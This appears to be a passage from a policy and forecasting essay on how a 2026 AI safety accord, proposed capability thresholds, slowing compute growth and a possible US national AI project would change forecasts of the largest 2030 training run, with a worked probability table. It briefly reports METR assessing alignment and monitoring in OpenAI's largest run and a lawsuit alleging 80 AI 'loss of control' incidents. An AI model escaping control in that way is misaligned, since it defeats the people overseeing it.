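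The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the first of the accord's terms as "press ahead". The accord's direct effect on the largest run is therefore close to zero.

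The accord could still lead to something stronger. Its signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI linked these assessments to its promises under the accord. An assessor can't stop a run, but a bad report would make it harder for the company to continue. California has also sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control".

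Both leading developers now want binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. It instead proposes a law that would, among other things, block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI proposed its own shared thresholds hours later but left open who would enforce them. Each company has a commercial interest in rules that bind its rivals. OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

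Neither proposal sets a limit in FLOP, but OpenAI's might come close. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which improves fairly steadily as developers add training compute. A limit based on perplexity would therefore restrain the largest pre-training runs, but only loosely, because better algorithms would let developers reach the same threshold with smaller runs. OpenAI's chief scientist also concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

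### What slower growth would cost

Whitfill and colleagues studied how a slowdown in compute would affect what AI can do. They use METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled every seven months. In their model, a longer horizon comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. It follows that

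**future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)**

with all growth measured on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon have grown at almost the same rate. If compute growth slowed to 1.9x a year, the low end of the company baseline, the horizon would double about every 13 months.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this projection, AI agents first succeed half the time on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay at 80% reliability is seven years. The slowdown comes entirely from OpenAI's expected spending, not from government action.

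One test of part of the model compared larger and smaller versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms were nearly the same and only the compute differed. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. But two families are a small sample, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. The model also assumes that AI cannot speed up research without more compute. Recent evidence from METR counts against that assumption. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI.

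Slower growth would make a public project's gain look larger when measured in years. A twofold gain equals about five months of growth at 5x a year but 13 months at 1.9x, with no extra chips, so forecasters should report the multiple first.

### How likely a national project is

Energy Secretary Chris Wright was already using the language of a national project in February 2025, when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). By 2026 people with very different politics were calling for public control. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the large AI companies, and some senior Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed shares or profit-sharing with OpenAI and Anthropic. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) argues that a few rich men should not control a weapon of mass destruction.

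The opposing case is partly about innovation. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, when competition is how we learn which ones work. Thierer objects to government shareholdings as well as outright ownership, and thinks taxes and general regulation could address the same concerns. If Thierer is right, a merged project would gain chips at first and then fall behind as fewer teams tried fewer ideas. Gibbons objects to the Manhattan Project comparison and wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

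The effect of these proposals on a compute forecast depends on what kind of control the government would take, and why. Owning half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would not by itself add any chips or merge any data centres. Common ownership might make a merger easier later, but until then the multiplier is 1x. Most of the 2026 arguments for public control are about safety, jobs and who holds power, and a government that took over for those reasons might well train smaller models. A forecast should therefore attach the multiplier to a decision to combine the computing of several leading developers for one very large run, rather than to US nationalization of AI in general.

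That event looks unlikely in the next few years. The administration has just endorsed self-policing, and Anthropic's new shareholders would expect compensation for any seizure. A war, a serious AI incident, or clear evidence that China was about to take the lead could change this quickly. In June the government showed that it will use its powers against a developer by requiring Anthropic to obtain export licences. Any probability is a judgement, because there is no set of past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

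### A worked mixture

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a national project by 2030 and that it would make the largest run five times as big. Both numbers are illustrative. The 5x is deliberately generous, close to the double-counted product of the three channels. The expected multiplier is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

so the mean rises by 40%. To see what happens to the rest of the forecast, take a baseline median of 5e28 FLOP for 2030, roughly the middle of the company range. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true figure is within a factor of four either way, the same spread as in the late-2026 baseline, and that it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

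| Forecast for 2030 | Without a project | With a 10% chance of 5x |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.3e28 | 1.3e28 |
| Median | 5.0e28 | 5.6e28 |
| Mean | 7.1e28 | 1.0e29 |
| 95th percentile | 2.0e29 | 3.2e29 |
| Chance of exceeding 2e29 | 5% | 11% |

The median rises by 11%, which is small compared with the sixteenfold width of the range. The lower end hardly changes, but the chance of a run above 2e29 FLOP doubles. Some runs that large may require more power or chips than will be available, since Epoch AI's central estimate of that limit for 2030 was also 2e29 FLOP.

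Multiplying the central line by 1.4 would give a median of 7e28. That is 40% too high if no project happens, which has a 90% chance in this example, and less than a third of the correct median of 2.5e29 if one does.

More realistic inputs shrink the effect. With the 2x that remains after likely losses, a 10% chance of a project raises the mean by only 10%. Adding a chance of restrictions can remove even that. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a project that doubles the largest run and a 20% chance of laws that halve it:

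0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.0

The mean returns to the baseline and the median falls by about 7%. Even the direction of the public adjustment depends on whether a national project is more or less likely than a slowdown.

It is therefore better to leave the central projection unchanged and publish the national project as a separate scenario with its own multiplier and probability. Readers who think the probability is 2% or 30% can then substitute their own figure. A combined distribution is also sound if the forecaster shows what went into it. The more useful version depends on the reader. A regulator planning staff for an ordinary year needs the median, while a grid operator deciding how much spare capacity to keep needs the upper tail.

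An appropriation of more than $100 billion a year for AI computing would justify raising the probability, as would a law or order that put several developers' data centres under one authority. Another large campus on federal land would not, because the company baseline probably already includes it.
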